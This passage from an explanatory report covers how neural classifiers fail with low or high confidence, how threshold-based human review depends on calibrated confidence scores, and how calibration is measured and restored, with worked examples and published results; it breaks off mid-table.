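# Graceful and confident failure in neural classifiers, and what calibrated uncertainty gives a human reviewer

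## Confidence scores, human review and two kinds of error

Graceful failure and confident failure are two ways a neural classifier can be wrong. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a scan or a paragraph of text, to one category from a fixed list. A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a large formula whose internal numbers engineers adjust until it reproduces the labels people gave to a set of examples. The classifier also outputs a confidence with each label, which is the probability, between 0 and 1, that it assigns to that label. In a graceful failure, the label is wrong and the confidence is low, which gives a reviewer a reason to look more closely. In a confident failure, the label is wrong but the confidence is as high as on outputs that people normally accept, so they tend to accept the error too.

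The distinction matters wherever people check a classifier's work but cannot afford to check all of it with equal care. That situation is about as old as practical neural networks. In the late 1980s a team at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a network to read digits from zip codes on US mail. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, remarked that a user cares less about the raw error rate than about how many items the machine must reject to reach a given accuracy. Their network misread 3.4% of the test digits. To get the errors down to 1% they had to set aside 5.7% of the digits, or 9% when they counted only the handwritten ones. (They tuned the cut-offs on the same test digits, so a fresh batch of mail would probably have cost somewhat more.)

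The U.S. Postal Service still divides the work this way. USPS (2024) described a center where more than 730 employees examine about 2.3 million address images a day to work out where badly addressed mail should go. In the 1990s, when the sorting machines could read fewer than half of addresses, the Postal Service ran 55 such centers. The machines now read about 99%.

### From raw scores to a confidence

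Just before a neural classifier computes probabilities, it produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. Shin and Kim (2026) describe the usual structure in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. The body of the network converts an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called features, and a final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of those features plus a constant for each class, $z = W\phi(x) + b$. In one image classifier they study, the final layer uses 768 features to compute 1,000 logits, one for each kind of object the classifier can name.

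A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little by itself. The softmax function turns the whole list into probabilities. For $K$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The classifier outputs the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is its confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition, and much of the literature calls the same quantity the maximum softmax probability.

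Suppose an animal classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and gives a photograph logits of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the output is "cat" at 84% confidence. If the cat logit rises from 4 to 6 and the others stay the same, the confidence rises to 98%. The exponential grows fast, so a small addition to a logit can change the probabilities a lot. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives this as one reason high confidence scores are so common.

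Adding the same amount to every logit in the formula doesn't change the probabilities, so the confidence depends only on how far the winning class's logit is above the others. The probabilities always add up to 1 over the listed classes, so with $K$ classes the confidence can never fall below $1/K$. For a yes-or-no classifier, that minimum is 50%, however poor the input. The formula also doesn't guarantee that labels given 84% confidence are right 84% of the time. Calibration is this agreement between confidence and accuracy, and only a comparison with known answers can establish it.

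### Two ways to bring in a reviewer

The simplest arrangement is to show a person every output with its confidence score. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, built a mobile app that does this for steel surface inspection. The inspector photographs the steel, and the app displays the type of defect, the confidence score, a severity level, a recommended action and a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the output. The inspector decides how to use the confidence score. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Note to Reviewer* describes a related plan to show human coders of injury reports the computer's suggested codes, though not necessarily its confidence, and to measure whether the suggestions make the coders more accurate or merely faster.

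In the other arrangement, people see only part of the output. Software accepts a label if its confidence reaches a review threshold and otherwise sends the case to a person. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) defines the accepted set as $A_t = \{X : c(X) \ge t\}$ and the review set as $R_t = \{X : c(X) < t\}$, where $t$ is the threshold and $c(X)$ is the confidence score on document $X$. Coverage is the share of cases in the accepted set.

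The Bureau of Labor Statistics runs a system like this at scale. Employers describe workplace injuries in a few lines of free text, and the bureau must turn each description into standard codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body and so on. It assigns the model's code only where the confidence exceeds a predetermined threshold. The bureau began in survey year 2014 by automatically assigning only 26% of occupation codes and no codes of other kinds, moved to neural networks in 2018, and reached about 92% of all codes for 2021–22. Between survey years 2022 and 2023, however, the automatically assigned share rose from 83% to 89% for occupation but fell from 92–95% to 72–84% for the other five tasks, according to the bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. In 2023 the bureau adopted a new version of the injury classification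 used for those five tasks, which probably explains most of the fall. Occupation codes come from a separate classification.

Statistical offices use different terms for these ideas. *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)*, a report from the Data Science Campus of the UK's Office for National Statistics, describes a method as classifying a record "confidently" if the probability exceeds an agreed threshold. The report's "match rate" is called coverage here, and its "matched accuracy" is the accuracy within the accepted set.

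Some systems use two thresholds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether two database records refer to the same person or thing. Software merges the records when the probability of a match is high, keeps them apart when it is low, and refers them to a person when it is in between. With two classes and symmetric cut-offs, this is equivalent to the single-threshold rule, since a match probability of 0.03 is a 97% confidence in "no match". Other possible applications of the framework include fraud detection, the triage of medical images and content moderation.

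The arrangements can also overlap. The steel app displays everything, but it attaches an automatic decision to a label only if the confidence is at least 0.90 and the scores of the top two classes differ by at least 0.10. It tags the rest "human review".

### Graceful and confident failure

A graceful failure is a wrong output whose confidence is low enough to warn the reviewer or send the case to review. A confident failure is a wrong output whose confidence is as high as that of outputs normally accepted. A threshold rule separates the two exactly, since wrong outputs below the threshold are graceful failures and the rest are confident failures. When a person sees every output, the boundary is the confidence level at which that person stops checking carefully, and an outsider has to infer it from their behavior.

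*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early statement of the danger in the AI safety literature, describes a hypothetical classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the data for human inspection. Some diagnoses will always be wrong, but here the safeguard also fails, because the network that made the mistake determines, through its confidence score, whether a doctor reviews the case. Amodei and colleagues had seen the pattern in their own work on speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings did badly on noisy ones and still gave high confidence to the wrong classifications.

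*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) draws much the same distinction, calling low-confidence errors "known unknowns" and high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns". It illustrates the latter with a classifier trained on photographs in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Color separates the two perfectly, so the classifier may rely on color alone and then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. Since confidence is of little use for finding such errors, the paper's method groups confidently labelled cases by similarity and has a human check a limited number of them, concentrating on the groups where errors keep turning up.

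In medical imaging, confident failure is usually called silent failure. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) defines it as an incorrect prediction with a high confidence score. In product design, "graceful failure" covers everything that helps a user carry on after software goes wrong. Google PAIR's design chapter *Errors + Graceful Failure* recommends, among other things, clear error messages and an easy return to manual control. This report uses the term more narrowly, to mean only that a wrong label comes with a warning. The PAIR chapter also describes "background errors", which neither the user nor the system registers, and recommends a dedicated process to look for them because user feedback is unlikely to reveal them.

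That advice applies especially to threshold review. A graceful failure goes to someone who may correct it, leaving a record of the correction, while a confident failure enters the database looking like a correct entry. Bureau of Labor Statistics slides from 2019 on the injury-coding system recommend holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing them, which is the straightforward way to find out what the accepted set contains.

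The harm from a confident failure depends on what someone would otherwise have done. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers that predict which online students will succeed, where a confident wrong prediction can lead an instructor to leave alone a student who needs help. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that systems which are "confidently wrong" can mislead the people operating them. When a reviewer sees every output, the danger is that a high confidence score discourages close checking.

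### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

The effect of how a classifier fails is easiest to see by comparing two classifiers with the same accuracy. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, classifiers A and B each get 1,000 wrong, so both are 90% accurate. Both accept the same 8,000 cases and send the same 2,000 to a reviewer, who corrects 90% of the errors among them. The classifiers differ only in how their errors are divided between the accepted and reviewed cases.

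| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 8,000 accepted (confident failures) | 160 | 640 |
| Errors among the 2,000 reviewed (graceful failures) | 840 | 360 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 756 | 324 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 84 | 36 |
| Residual errors | 244 | 676 |

With the same accuracy, the same workload and the same reviewer, B leaves almost three times as many errors. In general, if $E$ is the total number of errors, $E_R$ the number that fall in the review set and $r$ the share of those that the reviewer corrects, the residual error is

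$$E - r E_R.$$

For A this is $1{,}000 - 0.9 \times 840 = 244$, and for B it is $1{,}000 - 0.9 \times 360 = 676$.

A better reviewer does little for B, because even one who never misses an error leaves the 640 in the accepted set, which no one reviews. With A, a reviewer who caught only 43% of the errors in the reviewed cases would do as well. B's confidence still has some use. If the office ignored it and drew the 2,000 cases at random, they would contain about 200 errors, and about 820 errors would remain after review.

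The reviewer's work also differs between A and B. Of the cases sent to review, 42% are wrong under A and 18% under B, so with B the reviewer spends most of the day confirming correct labels. The reviewer can also introduce errors by changing labels that were correct. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* includes the reviewer's own mistakes in the loss that remains after review, and recommends measuring how often reviewers change correct outputs. If this reviewer changes 5% of the correct labels seen, that adds 58 errors under A and 82 under B.

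The sums above assume threshold review. If the reviewer instead sees all 10,000 outputs with their confidence, the result depends on how the displayed confidence affects the checking. Suppose the reviewer still catches 90% of errors in the low-confidence group, but skims the high-confidence group and catches only 30% there. Then 196 errors remain for A and 484 for B. Both figures improve because the accepted cases now get some review, but B still leaves more than twice as many errors as A, and the reviewer has to look at five times as many outputs as before. The 30% is an invented figure, and experiments are needed to find out how people actually respond to a displayed confidence.

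### Hard cases for the definitions

A single wrong output at 99% confidence does not show that a classifier's confidence is inflated. As Guo and colleagues explain calibration, out of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right, so 20 should be wrong. Likewise, a perfectly calibrated classifier that produces 10,000 outputs at 99% confidence gets about 100 of them wrong, and under a threshold of 0.95 each of these errors is a confident failure. Bungert and colleagues note that perfect calibration is compatible with a substantial number of silent failures. Miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy across a group of outputs. Ten errors among a hundred outputs at 99% confidence would be evidence of it.

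A perfect test record can also be misleading when it covers few cases. In the test of the steel classifier, all 33 outputs that cleared the threshold were right, but the 95% confidence interval that Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya compute for the accuracy of accepted outputs extends down to 89%.

Both definitions use the word "wrong", so they require a right answer, and experts sometimes disagree about what that is. Bungert and colleagues took one of their four test sets from CT scans of lung nodules, for which four raters had scored each nodule's malignancy from 1 to 5. They averaged the scores and labelled a nodule malignant if the average was above 2. A nodule with scores of 1, 1, 3 and 4 would average 2.25 and be labelled malignant, although two of the four raters gave it the lowest possible score. If a classifier called it benign with 97% confidence, that would be a confident failure by that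 label, even though those two raters might well agree with the classifier.

It seems best to keep the definition and admit that the reference answer here is a convention. A reviewer would want the classifier's confidence on this nodule to be near 50%. That would send the image to a person whichever label the classifier assigned, and a contested image needs a further opinion. The objection to the 97% is then that it hides a real disagreement, even if the label happens to match the reference answer.

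Some reference labels are wrong. In Le Cun and colleagues' zip code test, about a quarter of the errors came from incorrect reference digits, and some of the remaining images were ambiguous even to humans. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a method that marks a recorded label as a possible error for people to check when a model gives high probability to a different class. A list of a classifier's most confident failures is therefore likely to include some cases where the classifier was right. Bungert and colleagues found a possible example among their skin images, a failure so far inside the "benign" group that they suspected either a badly underrepresented type of lesion or a wrong label.

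An input may also belong to none of the classes. In the Google chapter's example, a user points a plant identification app at a dog. Every label on the app's list is then wrong, so the app can only fail, either gracefully or confidently. Softmax is badly suited to such inputs because it divides all the probability among the listed classes, leaving none for "none of these". Low confidence on every class is the nearest thing to a refusal, and classifiers often do not produce it. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed images of random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, higher than its 86% average on real digits that it misread.

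The missing class can be one that a user would take for granted. The data behind the steel classifier contain six types of defect and no images of sound steel, so the classifier must assign a defect label even to a flawless plate. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya therefore warn that "accept" in their app means a low-severity defect at high confidence, and never that the product is free of defects. *Bayes-TrEx* (2020) reports a related case in which a classifier for pictures of simple geometric shapes gave high confidence to the presence of one cube in a picture that had none. A shiny red cylinder was responsible, and removing it lowered the confidence to 29%.

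When people expect unusual inputs, they can route them by a rule that doesn't depend on confidence scores. In survey year 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had human coders handle every injury report that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because these cases were new and numerous. The machine's share of occupation codes fell from 90% to 65% that year. After the bureau added COVID-19 cases to the training data, it let the machine code them.

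### "Confident" compared with what?

The number of errors that count as confident can depend heavily on the threshold. *CropCop* (2026) describes a plant-health classifier with 120 classes. In tests of a compressed version of the network, 82 wrong outputs had a confidence above 0.95, 18 of them were above 0.99, and none were above 0.999. A claim that a classifier "makes no high-confidence errors" is uninformative without a threshold, and a developer who chooses the threshold after testing can nearly always make the claim true.

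The same confidence score can mean different things on different tasks. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, wrong outputs had an average confidence of 86% on handwritten digits, 80% on photographs in ten classes and 66% on photographs in a hundred classes. Correct digits tended to score higher than 86%, so a reviewer who knew the system could treat that score as a warning, even though an outsider might call it confident. The definition of confident failure therefore refers to the outputs normally accepted from a given classifier rather than to a fixed figure. The right threshold depends on how much harm errors do and how much effort reviews take.

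Raising the threshold turns confident failures into graceful ones, but it also sends more cases to human review, so a higher threshold is not always better. A classifier that gave 10% to each of ten classes on every input would never fail confidently under any sensible threshold, but it would send every case to a person and be of no use to them.

The steel classifier comes close to this, even though it labelled 268 of 270 test images correctly. Both errors had a confidence below 0.60, so both went to review and were graceful by the definition. But the threshold of 0.90 sent 237 images to review, or 88% of the test set, and 235 of those had correct labels. The inspector therefore checks more than a hundred images for each error found. Of the reviewed images, 223 had a confidence between 0.60 and 0.90. Their average confidence was 0.80, and all their labels were correct.

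With a threshold of 0.60, only 14 images would have gone to review, still including both errors. But choosing that threshold relies on the test answers, and with only two errors to base it on, it could easily fail on the next batch. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* requires the operator to choose the threshold on one set of data, test it on another, and not relax it after seeing the test errors.

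Counts of graceful failures should therefore be reported with the coverage. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which classifies scientific peer reviews as human-written, AI-generated or refined with a language model, is a more ordinary case than the steel inspector. Its average confidence is 0.91 when it is right and 0.72 when it is wrong. At a threshold of 0.80, it labels 79% of the peer reviews automatically, and 94.7% of those labels are right. People then have to read the other 21%, and about 42 in every 1,000 peer reviews get a wrong label that nobody checks.

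## Calibration: what it means, how it is measured and how it is restored

A review threshold of 0.90 is much easier to defend if outputs with a confidence of 0.90 really are right about 90% of the time. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as the condition

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the label the classifier outputs, $\hat{P}$ is its confidence and $Y$ is the correct label. The share of right outputs has to equal $p$ at each level of confidence separately. A classifier with 90% accuracy and an average confidence of 90% still fails it if some of its outputs are too confident and others not confident enough.

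This definition covers only the winning label. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) also describes stricter versions. Class-wise calibration requires the probabilities for each class, winning or not, to match how often that class turns out to be correct. Full multiclass calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. The stricter versions matter when an unlikely class is the dangerous one. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnosis system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumor, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. The doctor's next step may depend on the 10%, which top-label calibration does not cover.

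Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. As Kumar and colleagues point out, a program that gives every picture a 50% chance of showing a dog is perfectly calibrated if half the pictures show one.

### The reliability diagram

To check calibration, an analyst sorts outputs into bins by confidence, for example 0.80 to 0.90 and 0.90 to 1.00, because few outputs share exactly the same confidence. The analyst then computes the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy against the confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, while overconfident bins fall below it and underconfident bins lie above it. Lane recommends placing each point at the bin's average confidence, since the center of the bin can mislead when the outputs cluster toward one end. The diagram does not show how many outputs each bin contains, so Guo and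 colleagues print a histogram of the confidences above it.

Classifier B from the opening comparison got 92% of its 8,000 accepted outputs right and 82% of the 2,000 it sent to review. Suppose it gave every accepted output a confidence of 0.98 and every reviewed output 0.70. Its reliability diagram would then have two points. One lies 6 percentage points below the diagonal, where B is overconfident, and the other lies 12 points above it, where B is underconfident.

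### Calibration error as a single number

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. With $n$ outputs in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the accuracy in a bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ the average confidence. For B this gives

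$$0.8 \times |0.92 - 0.98| + 0.2 \times |0.82 - 0.70| = 0.048 + 0.024 = 0.072.$$

So B's confidence is off by about 7 percentage points on average. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.12 for B. Guo and colleagues suggest MCE for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters most, but they found it very sensitive to the choice of bins and less suited to small test sets.

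MCE would mislead anyone worried about confident failure in B, because the 12-point gap is in the group that a reviewer checks anyway, where B is right more often than its confidence suggests. The smaller gap covers the 640 errors that nobody reviews. Neither ECE nor MCE records the direction of a gap. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the average error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, which for B are 0.048 and 0.024. The overconfident part matters more for threshold review, especially near and above the threshold.

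### Log loss and the Brier score

ECE needs groups of outputs. Log loss and the Brier score instead give each output a penalty and average the penalties. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i(y_i).$$

In a two-class task, a wrong answer at 0.55 leaves 0.45 for the correct class, and $-\ln 0.45$ is 0.80. A wrong answer at 0.99 leaves only 0.01, for a penalty of 4.61. The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right label as 1 and a wrong one as 0. (Some papers sum the squared differences over all classes, which doubles the figures for a two-class task.)

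| Output in a two-class task | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Right at 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Right at 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Wrong at 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Wrong at 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.98 |

Both scores penalize a confident failure more heavily than a graceful one, but the Brier score never exceeds 1, while log loss has no upper limit. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.9999 has a log loss of 9.21. At a confidence of exactly 1 the loss is infinite, and a single such answer makes the average infinite too. For this reason, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score in *CalArena*, a large comparison of recalibration methods.

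Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If B's accepted outputs are right 92% of the time, a confidence of 0.98 gives an average Brier score of 0.0772, which is worse than the 0.0736 given by a confidence of 0.92. Any stated confidence adds the square of its distance from 0.92 to the score, which in this case is 0.06², or 0.0036.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy used this fact to split the Brier score into three parts. Let group $k$ contain a share $w_k$ of the outputs, all with confidence $c_k$ and with accuracy $a_k$, and let $\bar{a}$ be the overall accuracy. Then

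$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution increases as the groups differ more in accuracy. Uncertainty is the score a classifier would get if it always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence.

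For B the three parts are 0.0058, 0.0016 and 0.0900, so the Brier score is $0.0058 - 0.0016 + 0.0900 = 0.0942$. This is slightly worse than the 0.0900 B would have scored by giving every output a confidence of 0.90. B's confidences still help to choose cases for review, because their order is informative even though their values are poorly calibrated.

### What ECE can hide

If an analyst put all of B's outputs in one bin, the average confidence would be 0.924 and the accuracy 0.90, so ECE would fall from 0.072 to 0.024. B would be no better calibrated, and ECE would fall only because B's overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within the bin.

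Kumar and colleagues proved that, apart from sampling noise, grouping outputs into bins never raises the measured calibration error and can lower it. To measure the effect in practice, they recalibrated a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using held-out images. They then estimated its root-mean-square calibration error with different numbers of bins. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

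Finer bins introduce a different error, because each contains fewer outputs. Suppose a bin contains 100 outputs at a confidence of 0.90 from a perfectly calibrated classifier. By chance, the observed accuracy will differ from 90% by about 2.4 percentage points on average. ECE uses the absolute values of these differences, so they don't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets a positive score. ECE tends to be too low with too few bins and too high with too many. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that in one family of image classifiers, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate networks had lower or higher ECE.

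The measured calibration error also depends on where the bins are placed. Networks usually give high confidences, so with bins of equal width, most outputs fall in the top one or two, which largely determine the error. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, recommend bins with equal numbers of outputs instead. They found that rankings of recalibration methods then depended less on the number of bins.

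Doing without bins doesn't solve the problem, because the exact quantity that ECE approximates can jump when the outputs barely change. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example in which a two-class program outputs 0.5 on every case and half the cases belong to the positive class, so its calibration error is 0. Adding a different amount to each output, too small for any user to notice, gives every case its own number. In the example the case fully determines the class, so the true frequency at each number is either 0 or 1, and the calibration error rises to 0.5. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes the same kind of jump, but *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) proposes that noise in real data and training keeps such cases from arising in practice. The jump is a good reason to distrust ECE as a definition, but the choice of bins is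 a bigger concern when measuring an actual classifier.

ECE also usually covers only the top label. Nixon and colleagues added wrong labels to the training data and found that leaving out the other predictions mattered more as the share of wrong labels grew, because the second and third choices were then right more often. A doctor who reads down a list of possible diagnoses needs those lower probabilities to be calibrated too.

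For a reviewer, perhaps the most serious fault of ECE is that, as an average, it can hide a small group of badly calibrated outputs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs have a confidence of 0.99, but only 70 of them are right. The reviewer would expect one error among them and there are 30, yet the group adds just 0.0029 to ECE if it has a bin to itself. If it shares a bin with thousands of well-calibrated outputs, it may not be visible. In a milder case reported by Guo and colleagues, one network had an ECE of 1.18% after recalibration, but the gap between confidence and accuracy in its worst bin was 19.4 percentage points.

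Overconfidence in one group can also cancel out underconfidence in another at the same confidence level. If outputs at 0.90 are right 98% of the time on scans from one hospital and 82% of the time on equally many scans from another, the combined accuracy is 90% and the reliability diagram shows perfect calibration at that confidence. Lane describes a "grouping diagram" for finding such cases, which divides the inputs in each bin into two groups whose accuracies differ as much as possible. Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that a model be calibrated within many subgroups at once.

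The classes are an obvious set of subgroups to check. Nixon and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet classifier across all classes together by histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. ECE, which also pools the classes, fell from 0.067 to 0.015, a reduction of 78%. When they measured the error class by class and then averaged, it fell only from 0.224 to 0.181, or 19%.

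### Better estimates of calibration error

Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics and notes that researchers have been proposing about ten new ones a year. Some keep the bins but subtract the error expected from sampling noise. Kumar and colleagues borrowed an estimator of this kind from meteorology and showed that, when there are many bins, it needs far fewer labelled cases than the uncorrected estimate. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for the squared version of the error, the binned estimate is always biased, but that the bias becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

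The V-ECE method avoids bins by measuring how much recalibration would improve a classifier's score. If B's confidences changed from 0.98 and 0.70 to the accurate 0.92 and 0.82, its Brier score would fall from 0.0942 to 0.0884. This gain of 0.0058 equals the reliability term in Murphy's formula. With real data nobody knows the ideal correction, so the method fits one on part of the data and measures the gain on the rest. A poor correction gives a smaller gain than the ideal one, so on average the estimate can't exceed the true error. Berta and colleagues extend the approach from squared gaps to the absolute gaps used in ECE by changing the loss function.

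One test of V-ECE used predictions from 344 real classifiers. The true calibration error of a real classifier is unknown, so new labels were drawn from probabilities fixed in advance. On two-class tasks, most estimators that use the same outputs for learning and measuring overestimated the absolute error in 69–98% of trials, while the V-ECE variants did so in 13–34%. Even so, ECE with equally filled bins was about as accurate as standard V-ECE on these tasks. V-ECE had a clearer advantage with more than two classes. It was the most accurate of the five estimators tested there, but it typically recovered only about 72% of the true absolute error. Many of the two-class models were already well calibrated, so the results are weaker evidence about badly miscalibrated ones.

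Recalibration can also lower ECE while making the predictions worse. In the CalArena comparison, bin-based recalibration methods ranked well on ECE but often worsened the Brier score. Berta and colleagues therefore rank methods by the change in Brier score. Recalibration uses only the classifier's confidences and can't add information about the inputs, so the expected score can improve only through better calibration, and any loss of useful detail worsens it.

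An office that runs threshold review can use a simpler check, comparing how often accepted outputs are right with their average confidence. If people check a random 500 of B's accepted outputs, they should find about 460 right, while the average confidence implies 490. The standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so a 6-point gap would be hard to miss. Finding a problem confined to a few types of case would take a larger sample, or one concentrated on particular groups.

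### Platt scaling

Recalibration adjusts a trained network's outputs without changing the network itself, using held-out data (labelled cases that were not used in training). Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, was designed for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that produces scores instead of probabilities. It also works for a two-class neural network, whose output can be written as a single logit $z$. The probability of the positive class is then $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

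The engineer runs the network on the held-out cases and records each logit with the correct class. An optimizer then finds the two numbers $a$ and $b$ for which the adjusted probability

$$q = \sigma(az + b)$$

has the lowest log loss on those cases. From then on, software applies the same $a$ and $b$ to every new logit. For $z = 4$ the original probability is 0.98. If the fit gives $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, the new probability is $\sigma(1.5)$, or 0.82. The factor $a$ makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, and $b$ shifts them toward one class. The shift can change the label on a close case.

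Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it needs little data. But it assumes that the error has an S-shaped form, which *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes as typical of support vector machines and boosted trees. If the error has another shape, more data won't remove the mismatch.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression adjusts confidences using the step-shaped curve with the smallest squared error on the held-out data. The only constraint on the curve is that a higher original confidence never gets a lower adjusted one.

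Suppose six held-out outputs have confidences of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and their labels, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, give the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The second value is higher than the third, which breaks the rule that values must not decrease as confidence rises, so the algorithm replaces both with their average. The sequence becomes 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, which never decreases, so the algorithm stops. In a longer list, it would keep merging neighboring groups until no violation remained.

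The example also shows the method's weaknesses. Outputs of 0.70 and 0.80 both become 0.5, so a reviewer can no longer tell which the network was more confident about. Three correct labels were enough to raise 0.90 to 1, and a single later error at that level would make the log loss infinite. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) reports this problem on real data. With thousands of held-out cases, the steps become finer and more reliable, and the method can correct errors that no S-shaped curve would fit.

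For more than two classes, the usual approach is to fit a separate curve for each class against all the others, then rescale the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. This approach can change which class has the highest probability.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a simplification of Platt scaling that handles any number of classes with one number. It divides every logit by a temperature $T > 0$ before the softmax:

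$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The engineer collects the network's logits on held-out cases, finds the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on them, and uses that $T$ for every new input. The search takes a fraction of a second.

Suppose the logits are 4, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$, which leaves the logits unchanged, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the top class gets a probability of $54.6/58.3 = 0.94$. At $T = 2$, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, the exponentials are 7.4, 1.6 and 1, and the top class gets $7.4/10.0 = 0.74$.

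| Temperature | Top class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and dividing them by one below 1 raises it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the label and the accuracy do not change.

In a two-class task, temperature scaling also leaves the order of the cases by confidence unchanged. If an office always reviews the least confident 20%, it will review the same cases before and after scaling. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) gives this as the reason temperature scaling did not help its system choose which pixels of an image to refer to a person. With a fixed threshold, the workload does change. At $T = 2$, a two-class output needs an original confidence of about 0.988 to clear a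 threshold of 0.90, so more cases go to review. The office could get the same result by raising the threshold, but it would have to know how far to raise it.

The temperature that gives the lowest log loss does not always give the lowest calibration error. In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021) instead chose the temperature that minimized a smoothed version of the binned calibration error. This consistently gave better calibration than the standard procedure across the datasets and error measures they tried.

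### How well recalibration works

Guo and colleagues published the best-known results in 2017. One of the networks they tested was a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small color photographs in 100 classes. They fitted each method on 5,000 held-out images and tested it on 10,000 others, computing ECE with 15 bins.

| Method | ECE | MCE | Wrong labels | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
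| None | 16.53% | 35.5% | 27.83% | 1.50 |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 7.03% | 34.78% | 1.44 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 10.36% | 28.41% | 1.21 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 4.74% | 27.83% | 1.04 |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 45.62% | 38.77% | 2.56 |

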